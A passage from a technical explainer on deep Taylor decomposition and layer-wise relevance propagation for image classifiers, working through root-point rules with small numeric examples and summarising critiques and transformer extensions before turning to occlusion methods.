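For the example neuron, with weights (1, 2, −1), bias −1 and input (2, 1, 1), the direction is (2, 1, 0) and $w \cdot v = 4$. The sum is 2, so the step is 1/2, the root is (1, 0.5, 1) and the heatmap is (1, 1, 0). Blacking out only pixel 1 or only pixel 2 gave that pixel the whole score. Here both pixels lose half their brightness and each gets half the score. Pixel 3 gets nothing because it has the same value in the input and the root.

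Pixels have an upper limit as well as a lower one. The zᴮ-rule handles this by aiming at the least favourable image within the allowed range, which has the lowest value $l_i$ wherever the weight is positive and the highest value $h_i$ wherever it is negative. The direction is the input minus that image. With $w_i^-$ for the negative part of the weight, the rule is

$$R_i = \frac{x_i w_i - l_i w_i^+ - h_i w_i^-}{\sum_{i'} \left(x_{i'} w_{i'} - l_{i'} w_{i'}^+ - h_{i'} w_{i'}^-\right)}\, R_j.$$

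With pixels from 0 to 2, the least favourable image for the running neuron is (0, 0, 2). The direction is (2, 1, −1), $w \cdot v$ is 5 and the step is 0.4, which gives the root (1.2, 0.6, 1.4) and the heatmap (0.8, 0.8, 0.4). Bisection from the same starting image gave the same result, but this rule needs no search. The rule never assigns negative relevance, so pixel 3 again gets positive relevance for being darker than white.

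The limits must match the range of values the network receives. *Unlocking Layer-wise Relevance Propagation for Autoencoders* (2023) gives 0 to 255 as an example, while the network in the two-digit experiment received values from −0.5 for black to 1.5 for white. The limits also directly affect the heatmap. If the pixels in the running example could go up to 4 instead of 2, the same neuron and input would give the heatmap (0.57, 0.57, 0.86), making pixel 3 the most relevant of the three.

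Two more rules move all the inputs towards zero. The z-rule uses $v = x$ and reaches the dimmed picture from the first section. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026) write the gamma rule as the z-rule with each weight $w_i$ replaced by $w_i + \gamma w_i^+$. The direction is then $v_i = (1+\gamma)\,x_i$ for positive weights and $v_i = x_i$ for negative ones. At $\gamma = 0$ this is the z-rule, which Nishankar and colleagues describe as noisy at the level of pixels. A larger $\gamma$ reduces the noise but favours positive evidence, and the rule approaches the z⁺-rule as $\gamma$ grows without limit.

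| Rule | Direction $v$ | Suitable inputs | Root for the neuron | Heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | (1, 2, −1) | any real values | (1.67, 0.33, 1.33) | (0.33, 1.33, 0.33) |
| z | (2, 1, 1) | any range that includes zero | (0.67, 0.33, 0.33) | (1.33, 1.33, −0.67) |
| gamma, $\gamma = 0.25$ | (2.5, 1.25, 1) | non-negative activations | (0.75, 0.38, 0.5) | (1.25, 1.25, −0.5) |
| z⁺ | (2, 1, 0) | non-negative activations | (1, 0.5, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |
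| zᴮ, range 0 to 2 | (2, 1, −1) | pixels with fixed limits | (1.2, 0.6, 1.4) | (0.8, 0.8, 0.4) |

### What an admissible root rules out

One of Bach and colleagues' original rules, the αβ-rule, multiplies the positive evidence by $\alpha$ and the negative evidence by $\beta$, with $\alpha - \beta = 1$. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ gives the z⁺-rule. *Playing the network backward* (2026) notes that this is the same as the method Excitation Backprop. With $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$, the neuron in the running example gets the heatmap (2, 2, −2).

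We can find the root this heatmap implies by solving the Taylor formula for the root, $\tilde{x}_i = x_i - R_i/w_i$. The result is (0, 0, −1), where pixel 3 is darker than black. The rule therefore does not correspond to an admissible root for this input, and a defender of deep Taylor decomposition could reject the rule for that reason.

But the same calculation also gives an admissible root for a bad rule. The useless heatmap from the first section spreads the score evenly over all pixels, (0.67, 0.67, 0.67). Its implied root, (1.33, 0.67, 1.67), lies inside the pixel range and borders the correct linear region. This root is even closer to the picture than the z⁺ root, at a distance of 1.00 compared with 1.12. Requiring an admissible root excludes some heatmaps, but for a single neuron it can't separate a sensible division of the score from an arbitrary one, so preferring one direction needs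 some other justification.

Montavon and colleagues compared their rules with several versions of the older ones. The deep Taylor heatmaps looked much the same across networks and datasets, but the best parameters for the older rules varied. For example, $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ worked well on the network CaffeNet but gave overly sparse heatmaps on GoogLeNet. However, the older rules gave sharper heatmaps and assigned very little relevance to irrelevant parts of the picture. Montavon and colleagues left explaining this to future work.

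### Many neurons, many reference images

The network in the two-digit experiment adds up the outputs of 400 hidden neurons. ReLU outputs are never negative, so their sum is zero only when all of them are zero, and that point is the only admissible root. With this root and a slope of 1 for every output, each hidden neuron's relevance equals its output. The next step is to choose a separate root in pixel space for each hidden neuron.

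These roots generally differ. Suppose a network has a second neuron, $\max(0, x_2 + x_3 - 1)$, alongside the one in the running example. At (2, 1, 1) the second neuron has output 1. The z⁺-rule gives it the root (2, 0.5, 0.5) and the heatmap (0, 0.5, 0.5), so the heatmap for the combined score of 3 is (1, 1.5, 0.5). The first neuron's root dims pixel 1 but not pixel 3, while the second neuron's root dims pixel 3 but not pixel 1. The final heatmap therefore doesn't come from comparing the input with a single reference image. This means a reader can't inspect such an image to judge whether the comparison makes sense, as they could in the blurred-building cartoon.

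In return, it recovers the relevance lost at the nearest root of the whole two-digit network, because each active neuron uses a root point at its own hinge and its own non-zero slope. In the experiment, each heatmap summed to the network's output under both the w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule, and no pixel had negative relevance. The derivation guarantees both results, so observing them confirms that the calculation is correct but gives little evidence about whether the heatmaps highlight the right pixels.

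The w² heatmaps resembled those from the nearest root of the whole network, but they were blurred and did not line up exactly with the digits. The zᴮ heatmaps were also blurred and spread relevance over more pixels, but they covered the digits completely and lined up well with them. These differences fit the formulas. Under the w²-rule, a hidden neuron always divides its relevance in the same proportions, wherever the digit's strokes are, while the zᴮ-rule takes each pixel's brightness into account. The shapes were compared by eye, on a network designed to satisfy the method's assumptions.

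Combining many roots can also make heatmaps more stable. Montavon and colleagues illustrate this with the function $\max(x_1, x_2)$ for non-negative inputs, built from three hidden ReLU neurons with outputs

$$h_1 = \max(0, x_1 - x_2), \quad h_2 = \max(0, x_2 - x_1), \quad h_3 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2),$$

and a final score of half their sum. At (1, 0.99) the gradient is (1, 0), so multiplying gradient and input gives the heatmap (1, 0). At (0.99, 1) the heatmap flips to (0, 1), although the input has hardly changed. With the z⁺-rule, $h_3$ divides its share between both inputs in proportion to their size, and the heatmap only moves from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505).

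### The relevance model

In a network with several hidden layers, a neuron's relevance is no longer equal to its output. It depends on all the layers above, and a Taylor decomposition needs it as a function of the neuron's inputs. Montavon and colleagues supply this function by assumption. They write the relevance of neuron $j$ as

$$R_j = a_j\, c_j,$$

where $a_j$ is the neuron's activation, meaning its output, and $c_j$ is a positive factor that they treat as constant near the current input. The factor describes how much use the rest of the network makes of the neuron.

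If $c_j$ is constant, the relevance behaves like the output of another ReLU neuron, with every weight and the bias multiplied by $c_j$. This scaling does not change where the sum is zero, so the root does not move. The factor also cancels in the general formula, because it appears in both the numerator and the denominator. All the rules for a single neuron therefore still apply, and $c_j$ does not need to be calculated.

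Suppose the running neuron (activation 2) and the second neuron (activation 1) feed an output neuron $\max(0, a_1 + 2a_2 - 1)$. The score is 3. The z⁺-rule gives each hidden neuron a relevance of 1.5, so the factors are 0.75 and 1.5. Applying the rule again splits the running neuron's relevance into (0.75, 0.75, 0) and the second neuron's into (0, 0.75, 0.75). The final heatmap is (0.75, 1.5, 0.75), which adds up to the score of 3.

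The factor isn't exactly constant. If the first activation falls from 2 to 1, the score falls to 2 and the first neuron's relevance becomes 0.67, so its factor drops from 0.75 to 0.67. Montavon and colleagues argue that in real networks a single activation only weakly affects its own factor, because the factor contains sums over many other neurons. This argument has to hold at every layer. Their proof that the relevance still has the form "activation times factor" one layer down uses the z⁺-rule, so they apply that rule to all hidden layers and use the w²-rule or the zᴮ-rule only for the pixels.

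Montavon and colleagues also tried a version that estimates the relevance function instead of assuming it. Their min-max relevance model is a small additional network that predicts a neuron's relevance from the activations below it. The model includes a bias that depends on the relevances in the layer above. This bias can only lower the model's output, and is meant to keep it at zero when no higher-level feature matches what the model detects. They trained the model to minimise the squared error between predicted and actual relevance.

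On the two-digit task with a deeper network, the trained and untrained versions produced heatmaps of similar quality. The network's first layer of 400 neurons fed 100 units, each summing four of those neurons, followed by a second layer of 400 neurons. The trained version nearly conserved relevance, and the untrained version conserved it exactly. The paper applied the untrained version to CaffeNet and GoogLeNet because searching for roots in these networks took too much computation, and this version adds no training to a network that may already have taken weeks to train. In the eight photographs shown, the heatmaps mostly cover the whole object, including both frogs in a picture with two. For overlapping sheep against a background of the same colour, a significant amount of relevance fell on the background.

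A pixel that has no influence on the score can receive relevance even if every layer conserves relevance. Sarpong and Commey point out that some LRP rules have this defect. It arises, for example, in a small network with $h_1 = \max(0, x_1 + x_2)$, $h_2 = \max(0, x_1)$ and the score $\max(0, h_1 - h_2)$. For non-negative pixels the score equals $x_2$, so pixel 1 has no effect. At (1, 1), however, the z⁺-rule assigns the whole score of 1 to $h_1$ and then divides it equally between the two pixels. These two steps use incompatible root points. The root for the output neuron lowers $h_1$ while $h_2$ stays at 1, but the root for $h_1$ sets pixel 1 to zero, which would also set $h_2$ to zero.

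### Why the biases must not be positive

Montavon and colleagues kept all biases at or below zero in the two-digit experiment, which guarantees that the all-zero input scores zero. Like the black image, that input may be useless as a root, but the sum must cross zero somewhere between the actual input and the all-zero one, and the z-rules use that crossing.

A positive bias can remove the crossing. If the running neuron had a bias of 2 instead of −1, blacking out pixels 1 and 2 would still leave a sum of −1 + 2 = 1. The z⁺ formula would then give a root past black, at (−0.5, −0.25, 1), which no ReLU layer could produce. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) note in *A Rigorous Study Of The Deep Taylor Decomposition* that roots of the gamma rule can similarly leave the range of ReLU activations. For a neuron considered on its own, this requires a positive bias.

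Pretrained networks usually have some positive biases. In CaffeNet and GoogLeNet, Montavon and colleagues treated each positive bias as an extra input that can receive relevance, and added it to the denominator of the rule. For the neuron with a bias of 2, the score is 5 and the two supporting pixels receive 1.67 each. The bias receives the remaining 1.67, so the heatmap accounts for only two thirds of the score. Montavon and colleagues advise people who train their own networks to force the biases to be zero or negative. They add that this makes fewer neurons active at a time, which helps keep their relevances separate.

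### Learning the roots from data

The directions above come from the weights, the current input and the limits of its range, but not from the training data, which could show how a neuron's inputs vary. A weight can be negative simply because the neuron has to cancel a disturbance such as a change in lighting. Sixt and Landgraf credit Kindermans and colleagues, who published the PatternAttribution method in 2018, with examining how the deep Taylor rules deal with such noise and proposing to learn the root points from data.

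In the general formula, this means estimating $v$ from how the inputs change with the neuron's output. Suppose that in the training images pixels 1 and 2 brighten equally whenever the example neuron's sum rises, while pixel 3 stays the same on average. The learned direction is then (1, 1, 0), which gives the root (1.33, 0.33, 1) and the heatmap (0.67, 1.33, 0). Pixel 3 has a nonzero weight but receives no relevance because it carries no signal in the data. The z⁺-rule also gives it none, but only because that rule assigns zero relevance to every input with a negative weight. A learned direction is measured from data instead of set by an arbitrary convention, but the explanation of a fixed network then also depends on the images used to estimate that direction.

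*Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers* (2024) addresses another weakness: the root chosen by a rule may lie outside the linear region around the input. Its method relates ideal roots to the relevances that a network passes down, learns a general procedure for inferring roots by gradient descent, and selects the final root by constrained optimisation. The paper reports significantly better explanations for a range of classifiers.

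Nishankar and colleagues report that Li and colleagues found that existing LRP rules correspond to reference points that disregard either the network's weights or the features of the input, and that making the reference depend on the weights changes which evidence the heatmap shows as relevant. For the running neuron, for example, the w²-rule takes its direction from the weights alone and the z-rule from the input alone, and their heatmaps give pixel 3 relevance scores with different signs.

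### Expansion points in transformers

The derivation assumes ReLU neurons, but many image classifiers are now vision transformers. These cut the picture into patches and represent each patch by a vector called a token. In an attention layer, each token receives a weighted average of vectors called values, one computed from each token. The weights come from a softmax over similarity scores between pairs of tokens. Vision transformers therefore use three operations that a ReLU neuron doesn't have: the softmax, the product of weights and values, and a normalisation step that rescales each token.

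A softmax output is always greater than zero, so it has no root point. Achtibat, Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, therefore use an expansion point, where they take the slopes without requiring the function to be zero. They rearrange the Taylor expansion at a point $\tilde{x}$ as

$$f(x) = \sum_i J_i\, x_i + \tilde{b},$$

where $J_i$ is the slope at $\tilde{x}$ and $\tilde{b}$ collects everything else, including the approximation error. Each input receives its slope times its own value, and $\tilde{b}$ absorbs the rest. The slopes belong to the expansion point, but the comparison is in effect with an input of zero.

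For the softmax, they choose the actual input as the expansion point. If $s_i$ are the softmax outputs and $R'_i$ the relevances arriving from above, the rule is

$$R_i = x_i \Big( R'_i - s_i \sum_j R'_j \Big).$$

For the inputs (1, 0), the softmax outputs are 0.73 and 0.27. Suppose the first output has relevance 0.73 and the second has none. The rule then passes 0.20 to the first input and nothing to the second, and 0.53 stays in $\tilde{b}$. Achtibat and colleagues defend this loss by noting that a softmax of $N$ zeros still gives $1/N$ for each output, so part of the output does not come from the inputs. They also report that most ways of enforcing conservation here can make the calculation numerically unstable.

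*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) derives the same rule by applying the chain rule to gradient times input. Because of the implicit comparison with zero, adding 1 to both inputs changes the relevances from (0.20, 0) to (0.39, −0.20), even though the softmax is unchanged. The first section described this effect for logits. The relevances still have the same sum, but the second input now counts as evidence against the output.

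The product of an attention weight and a value resembles the example $x_1 x_2$ from the first section, where the choice of root determined how much relevance each factor received. Achtibat and colleagues take the slopes at the input and distribute the leftover term evenly, which gives each factor half. Shapley values give the same division. This method from game theory averages each factor's contribution over all orders of introducing the factors, starting from zero.

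Normalisation needs a different expansion point. Doubling a token hardly changes its normalised version, so the slopes at the input, multiplied by the input, sum to almost zero. With common settings, $\tilde{b}$ would absorb more than 99 percent of the relevance. Ali and colleagues had already avoided this in 2022 by treating the scaling factor as a constant. Achtibat and colleagues show that an expansion at zero, without the leftover term, leads to the same rule, which passes all relevance through unchanged. So one method uses different expansion points for different operations, chosen largely for the practical purpose of preserving relevance.

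Ali and colleagues also hold the attention weights constant, so relevance flows only through the values. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) explains that no relevance then reaches the attention weights and the softmax rule never applies. The heatmap shows which patches supplied the content but not why the network attended to them. *Playing the network backward* lists DAVE (2026) as another method that does this.

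For images, the evidence for propagating relevance through the softmax is modest. Achtibat and colleagues replaced patches in order of relevance, once starting with the least relevant and once with the most relevant, and measured the area between the two curves of the network's confidence. A larger area is better. On the vision transformer ViT-B-16, AttnLRP scored 6.19. Holding attention constant scored 6.06 with the gamma rule in the linear layers and 2.53 with the ε-rule, which is the z-rule with the bias and a small stabilising constant in the denominator. So the rule for the linear layers mattered far more than the treatment of attention. On the language model LLaMA 2-7b, where Achtibat and colleagues saw no visible noise and used the ε-rule for both methods, the gap was larger. For next-word prediction on Wikipedia text, AttnLRP scored 10.93 and holding attention constant scored 7.85.

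Later comparisons don't settle the matter either. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) applied both approaches to transformers for gene-expression data. AttnLRP scored better than the rule with constant attention on two of three models (1.28 against 1.20 and 5.14 against 4.95), but worse on the third (0.95 against 1.09). In Nishankar and colleagues' tests on vision transformers, propagating through the softmax kept only 0.29 of the relevance, compared with 0.82 for constant attention. On ViT-B the softmax version located objects better, but its conservation error was more than twice as large. They chose constant attention because they wanted the heatmap to decompose the classifier's score.

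New architectures keep adding layers for which nobody has derived a rule. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) defines rules for elementary operations instead of whole layers, so the rules cover any network built from those operations. Nishankar and colleagues reduce the attention layers of current vision transformers to four types of operation: linear maps, products, normalisations or gates, and rearrangements. For instance, merging neighbouring patches is a linear map, and they apply the z⁺-rule to it in its gamma form with $\gamma = 0.25$.

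They also tested five vision transformers that merge patches between stages without such rules. An extension of the older rules made the relevance either fall to exactly zero in the deeper layers or grow to several times the score. The heatmaps still located the objects well, because a heatmap whose values add up to zero can still have its highest values on the object.

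## Whether layer-wise root points are valid

Deep Taylor decomposition computes its root points from a formula and never runs the network on them. It therefore assumes that the slopes at each root still describe the network at the actual input. Sixt and Landgraf (2022) found that the roots often violate this assumption. They also argue that even with valid roots, the method either reduces to an older, simpler one or allows almost any heatmap.

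### Where a first-order expansion is exact

A ReLU network is a linear function inside a linear region, so a first-order expansion is exact there. The slopes may be quite different in another region. Montavon and colleagues check that each search line stays within the allowed inputs and contains a root when they derive their rules, but they don't check that the root is in the same linear region as the input.

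Sixt and Landgraf's first proposition is that working layer by layer doesn't enlarge the area from which a valid root can come. They argue from the output downwards, starting with the expansion of the score, which is exact only while no neuron in the last layer switches between active and inactive. The relevance one layer down depends on the slopes above it, so it has the same limits plus those of its own layer.

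This is too strict for a method that gives every neuron its own root. Suppose a network adds the output of a neuron $\max(0, x_1 - 1.5)$ to that of the running neuron. At (2, 1, 1) the score is 2.5 and the gradient is (2, 2, −1). The z⁺ root of the running neuron is (1, 0.5, 1), where the other neuron is inactive and the network's gradient is (1, 2, −1). The root is therefore in a different linear region of the network, but the running neuron's heatmap (1, 1, 0) still sums to its output of 2, because its expansion doesn't involve the other neuron. Sixt and Landgraf themselves accept any point on a neuron's active side for networks with one hidden layer. Their proposition holds for those networks only if all the neurons must share a single root.

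The limits from later layers are harder to avoid. In the two-layer network from the previous section, the running neuron (activation 2) and the neuron $\max(0, x_2 + x_3 - 1)$ (activation 1) feed an output neuron $\max(0, a_1 + 2a_2 - 1)$ with a score of 3. The relevance model treats the running neuron's factor as a constant 0.75, which is the score divided by $a_1 + 2a_2$. But at the root (1, 0.5, 1), the activations are 0 and 0.5, and the score and the factor are both 0. A true expansion at that point would leave the running neuron with no relevance to redistribute. The factor is reliable only if the root stays in the same linear region, and Sixt and Landgraf point out that nothing in the method guarantees this.

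They also considered replacing the ReLU with a smooth function, which has no region boundaries. A network with $n$ layers then involves derivatives of order $n$, and nobody knows how such long chains of derivatives behave.

### Fixed roots lead back to the gradient

Suppose that every root stays where it is when the input changes slightly. A hidden neuron's relevance is then a slope times the difference between its activation and a constant. The next step down uses only the slope of that expression, so the constant has no effect. Repeating this through all the layers multiplies the slopes together, which is how the chain rule computes the ordinary gradient. Sixt and Landgraf's second proposition states the result, which for a pixel root with zero relevance is

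$$R_p = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_p}\,(x_p - \tilde{x}_p).$$

The hidden-layer roots no longer appear in the calculation. In the two-layer network, the gradient at (2, 1, 1) is (1, 4, 1). Dimming the picture to four sevenths of its brightness gives the root (1.14, 0.57, 0.57), so the heatmap is (0.86, 1.71, 0.43). Applying the z⁺-rule twice gave (0.75, 1.5, 0.75).

The proof holds if all hidden neurons share one pixel root. If they have separate fixed roots, each pixel receives its gradient times its value, minus an offset that is constant within the linear region. This heatmap can differ from the formula, but the gradient still determines how it changes with the input.

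Sixt and Landgraf consider fixed roots a sensible choice because one search per linear region would be enough. But the roots may jump at the boundary between regions, and the heatmap would jump with them. Deep Taylor decomposition was supposed to be more stable than the gradient in this respect.

The z-rule illustrates the equivalence. Without biases, every neuron's dimmed root is the all-zero input for any image, and the rule becomes gradient times input. The neuron in the running example has a bias of −1, so its z-rule scores are only proportional to gradient times input. Gradient times input gives (2, 2, −1), and the z-rule scales this down to (1.33, 1.33, −0.67). The w² and z⁺ roots change with the input, so the second proposition doesn't apply to them.

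### Moving roots and the freedom they allow

If a root moves when the input changes, the difference between activation and root depends on how both change, so the root's rate of change enters the slope passed down to the next layer. The theory restricts where a root may lie but not how fast it may move, and Sixt and Landgraf conclude that one could justify any explanation by choosing this rate.

A small calculation supports most of this claim. In the two-layer network, the z⁺ root of the output neuron is (0.5, 0.25), which gives each hidden neuron a relevance of 1.5. The root can either stay there or move to $(0.5 + d,\ 0.25 - d/2)$ whenever the second activation rises by $d$. The two roots coincide for the picture itself, where $d$ is zero, and both give the output neuron a sum of zero for every $d$. The next step uses the nearest pixel root for each hidden neuron's relevance.

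| | Root stays | Root moves |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel slopes of the first neuron's relevance | (1, 2, −1) | (1, 1, −2) |
| Pixel slopes of the second neuron's relevance | (0, 2, 2) | (0, 3, 3) |
| Heatmap | (0.25, 1.75, 1) | (0.25, 1, 1.75) |

All the pixel roots lie within the pixel range and in the picture's linear region. Both heatmaps are positive and add up to 3, but pixels 2 and 3 have swapped places.

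"Any explanation" is still slightly too strong, because a pixel that no active neuron depends on gets zero relevance whichever roots are chosen. The freedom also requires separate pixel roots. The slopes add up to (1, 4, 1) in both columns, so a shared pixel root would give the same heatmap twice. Deep Taylor decomposition uses separate roots, so it still has this freedom.

The result concerns the theory more than any particular rule, because choosing a rule determines the heatmap. But the derivation can't justify choosing that rule over others. Sixt (2024) repeated this conclusion in a doctoral thesis, describing the method as either under-constrained or reducible to gradient times input.

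### Measuring the roots of a random network

To test whether the standard rules choose valid roots in practice, Sixt and Landgraf built a three-layer network with ten inputs and ten neurons per layer. They gave it random weights and non-positive biases and did not train it. For 1,000 random inputs with an output above 0.1, they calculated the roots explicitly and compared the gradient at each root with the gradient at the input. Two points in the same linear region must have equal gradients, so the gradient at a valid root should match the gradient at the input.

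With the gamma rule at $\gamma = 1$, only 38.70 percent of the roots had the same gradient as the input. The share was also below 100 percent for the w²-rule, the z⁺-rule and an expansion at zero. For 13.85 percent of the gamma roots, the network's output was exactly the same as at the input, although moving to a root is supposed to remove what the heatmap explains.

These percentages don't directly measure how many decompositions fail, because a root can fail the gradient test even when the expansion of its own neuron is exact, as in the example with $\max(0, x_1 - 1.5)$. Sixt and Landgraf also locate the roots inconsistently. Their derivation divides the neuron's sum by $w \cdot v$ to get the length of the step, but their pseudocode divides the neuron's relevance by it. In the two-layer network, the running neuron has a sum of 2 and a relevance of 1.5, so the z⁺ step in the pseudocode ends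 at (1.25, 0.63, 1), where the sum is still 0.5. For a neuron with no relevance, the step has length zero and the "root" is the input itself. If the experiment followed the pseudocode, some of the points it tested were not roots, and some of the unchanged outputs came from neurons with no relevance.

Sixt and Landgraf defend their use of a small untrained network by arguing that one counterexample disproves a general claim. They expect larger networks to do worse, because the number of linear regions can grow exponentially with depth. That prediction is less certain, because Patel and Montúfar (2024) prove in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks* that networks which learn low-dimensional features have fewer linear regions around the data. A random network may therefore be a poor guide to how often roots fail in a trained one. Some researchers who use the method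 nonetheless accept the basic objection, which motivated the learned root search in *Effective Optimization of Root Selection Towards Improved Explanation of Deep Classifiers*.

### Heatmaps that ignore the class

In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) had already reported a problem that users can see without calculating any roots. The z⁺-rule produced almost identical heatmaps for two different outputs of the network VGG-16, "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel", on the same photograph. With both heatmaps scaled to values between 0 and 1, the L1 norm of their difference (the sum of the absolute differences) was 0.000371.

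This happens because the z⁺-rule passes on only positive shares. Consider a layer with two neurons, A and B, above another two-neuron layer. A sends 70 percent of its relevance to the first lower neuron and 30 percent to the second, while B sends 40 and 60 percent. If all the relevance starts at A, the first lower neuron receives 0.7; if it starts at B, it receives 0.4. With the same shares in each further layer, these values become 0.61 and 0.52, then 0.583 and 0.556. The difference shrinks to 30 percent of its previous size at every layer, so after five layers it is about 0.002 and the starting point hardly affects the result.

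In a real network, each layer corresponds to a matrix of such shares, and the backward pass multiplies the matrices together. Sixt and colleagues prove that a product of non-negative matrices converges to a rank-one matrix as the number of layers grows, provided that the matrices approach a limit with no zero columns and no two columns at right angles. A rank-one matrix turns every starting vector into a multiple of the same vector, so the explained class can change only the heatmap's scale or sign. The scale disappears when software normalises the heatmap for display.

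The w²-rule and the zᴮ-rule also produce only non-negative shares, so the theorem applies to them too. Positivity was one of the two properties Montavon and colleagues required of a good heatmap, but enforcing it at every layer of a deep network gradually removes the information about which class the heatmap is explaining.

Convergence is slower in convolutional layers, where each neuron receives input from only a small area. If these areas don't overlap, relevance can't mix between locations, and each location converges separately. Negative relevance can prevent convergence, but a little of it may not be enough. The αβ-rule with $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 1$ still converged in the experiments, while much larger values avoided convergence but made the heatmaps noisy. PatternAttribution, which learns its root points from data, also converged in practice, although Sixt and colleagues could not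 prove that it must.

They checked these predictions on 200 images per network, using a small CIFAR-10 network, VGG-16 and ResNet-50. First, they ran the randomisation check that Adebayo and colleagues proposed in 2018, which scrambles the weights from the last layer down. Scrambling changes the prediction, so a heatmap that explains the prediction should change too. They also put random relevance vectors into a chosen layer and measured whether the vectors pointed in the same direction after the backward pass.

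Of the methods with modified backward rules, only DeepLIFT passed. It propagates differences between the input and a reference image, such as a black or blurred picture, backward through the network and lets positive and negative contributions influence each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed that interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. The modified version still compared the input with a reference image, so DeepLIFT's success depended on how it handles signs.

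### Combining rules, and a test with known objects

One remedy is to use different rules in different layers. Sixt and Landgraf describe a composite by Kohlbrenner and colleagues (2020), which applies the z⁺-rule to the convolutional layers and the z-rule to the fully connected layers at the top. The z-rule passes on negative relevance in the layers where the classes are separated, so the heatmap changes with the explained class. Sarpong and Commey describe composites as empirically more faithful to a model's behaviour than any single rule.

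Sixt and Landgraf accept that the composite fixes the class problem but consider the fix superficial. Below the fully connected layers, the z⁺-rule still produces nearly the same pattern for each location whatever the class, and the upper layers can only make that pattern stronger or weaker. If the last convolutional layer has 8 by 8 locations, the class effectively controls only the strengths of 64 fixed patterns. That may be enough to tell a dog on the left from a cat on the right, but not to show which details of the dog mattered.

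*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) defended the z⁺-rule itself, using a benchmark in which a network answers questions about computer-generated scenes. The exact outline of each object is known, so researchers can test whether a heatmap highlights the relevant one. One measure takes the highest-ranked pixels, as many as the object contains, and calculates the share that fall on the object. In one comparison on correctly answered questions, LRP scored 0.72, Excitation Backprop (which uses the z⁺-rule) 0.69, and integrated gradients 0.53. The paper suggested that class-insensitivity might become dominant only in networks with very many layers.

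Sixt and Landgraf trained the same type of network to a similar accuracy, 93.47 percent compared with 93.3, and computed 1,000 heatmaps with the z⁺-rule. For each image they explained the correct answer, a wrong answer of the same kind, and the correct answer to a different question. The highlighted area moved when they changed the question, but not visibly when they changed only the answer.

They attribute this to the architecture. The network forms pairs of locations in its convolutional output and attaches a representation of the question to every pair. The question enters before the last layers and can affect which locations are active, even if the heatmap ignores everything above that point. The benchmark tests whether the heatmap highlights the object the question is about, and a method can do this without explaining the answer.

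Some similarity between the two heatmaps is expected, however. If the question is about an object's shape, the evidence for "cube" and the evidence against "sphere" are both on that object, so the heatmaps should highlight the same place. They should differ in sign or detail, but the z⁺-rule can't show evidence against an answer. Sixt and Landgraf also warn that if someone altered the last layers so that the network answered "sphere" for cubes, the heatmap would not reveal the change.

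### Whether randomisation checks are fair

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) disputes the test itself. According to the summary by Zheng, Sang and Xu (2025) in *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective*, it argues that randomisation checks rank the same methods differently from occlusion tests, which hide parts of the image. Randomising a network from the top down also tends to preserve the scale of the activations, so neurons with large activations keep contributing strongly. A heatmap that depends on those neurons may then look similar even though the prediction has changed.

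This weakens the inference that a heatmap is useless if it does not change. It does not explain the cat and spaniel heatmaps or the unchanged answers in the CLEVR-XAI re-run, because those comparisons changed only the explained output, not the weights.

Zheng and colleagues accept that the heatmaps are insensitive, but argue that the methods show the input information the network uses, not how much each pixel contributed to the score. Their main theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer and random weights. They ignore biases, so a ReLU is active only if its weight vector points to the same side as the input. Adding up the weight vectors of many active neurons cancels the parts perpendicular to the input and leaves a vector close to the input. The same happens with new random weights, so the heatmap still resembles the picture.

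This would explain why heatmaps from random networks can look convincing, with clear outlines of objects. The explanation also applies to Guided Backpropagation, which the rank-one theorem does not cover. However, the theorem describes random networks, and Zheng and colleagues rely on experiments for trained ones. Accepting their interpretation also means giving up the claim that a relevance value is a share of the score, which was the reason for introducing root points.

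### Using the rules without the derivation

One can also keep the propagation rules and drop the claim that Taylor's theorem justifies them. A rule is then a design choice, judged by how well its heatmaps perform in tests. Montavon and colleagues come close to this view in their 2019 overview of LRP, where they advise users to inspect the properties of each layer and to ask people which kind of explanation they understand best. Sixt and Landgraf object that this leaves the choice of root to the user. Test results can narrow that choice, but testing a heatmap by removing pixels requires choosing what to replace them with, which is again the problem of choosing a reference image.

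Recent methods still use the vocabulary of deep Taylor decomposition but choose its components for practical reasons. *Layer-Wise Modality Decomposition for Interpretable Multimodal Sensor Fusion* notes that, to enforce conservation, earlier work usually replaced the slope of an element-wise non-linearity with the identity, which passes relevance through unchanged. *Fast and Accurate Explanations of Distance-Based Classifiers by Uncovering Latent Explanatory Structures* (2025) builds a relevance model by holding part of the expression constant, as Montavon and colleagues did. It then places each reference point on a line segment that starts at zero, at a position set by a hyperparameter between 0 and 1.

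## Removing an object by blurring, greying or filling in

Deep Taylor decomposition relies on root points that people don't normally inspect. A more direct way to find the evidence for a classification is to change part of the image, run the classifier again and attribute the drop in score to the changed region. The changed image then serves as a reference image that people can inspect and that the classifier has actually scored. Because an image cannot have missing pixels, any removed pixels must be replaced, and the heatmap depends on what replaces them.

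### The sliding grey square

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, tested whether a network recognised objects or only their surroundings by sliding a grey square across a photograph and recording the probability of the correct class at each position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a ball, covering the dog's face sharply lowered the probability of "pomeranian" and made "tennis ball" the most probable label. In a picture of a car, the strongest feature in the network's last convolutional layer responded to the lettering on the car, but the probability depended most on the wheel, so a strong response inside the network can be a poor guide to what the score depends on.

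The method is simple but slow. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) moved a 29-pixel square in steps of three pixels over pictures 224 pixels wide, which takes 66 × 66 = 4,356 runs of the classifier per picture. The method also tests only one region at a time. If a picture contains two frogs, covering either one may leave the score unchanged, in which case the heatmap marks neither frog as important.

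The neuron in the running example has the score $\max(0, x_1 + 2x_2 - x_3 - 1)$, which is 2 for the picture (2, 1, 1). The table shows what happens when different values replace the picture's pixels.

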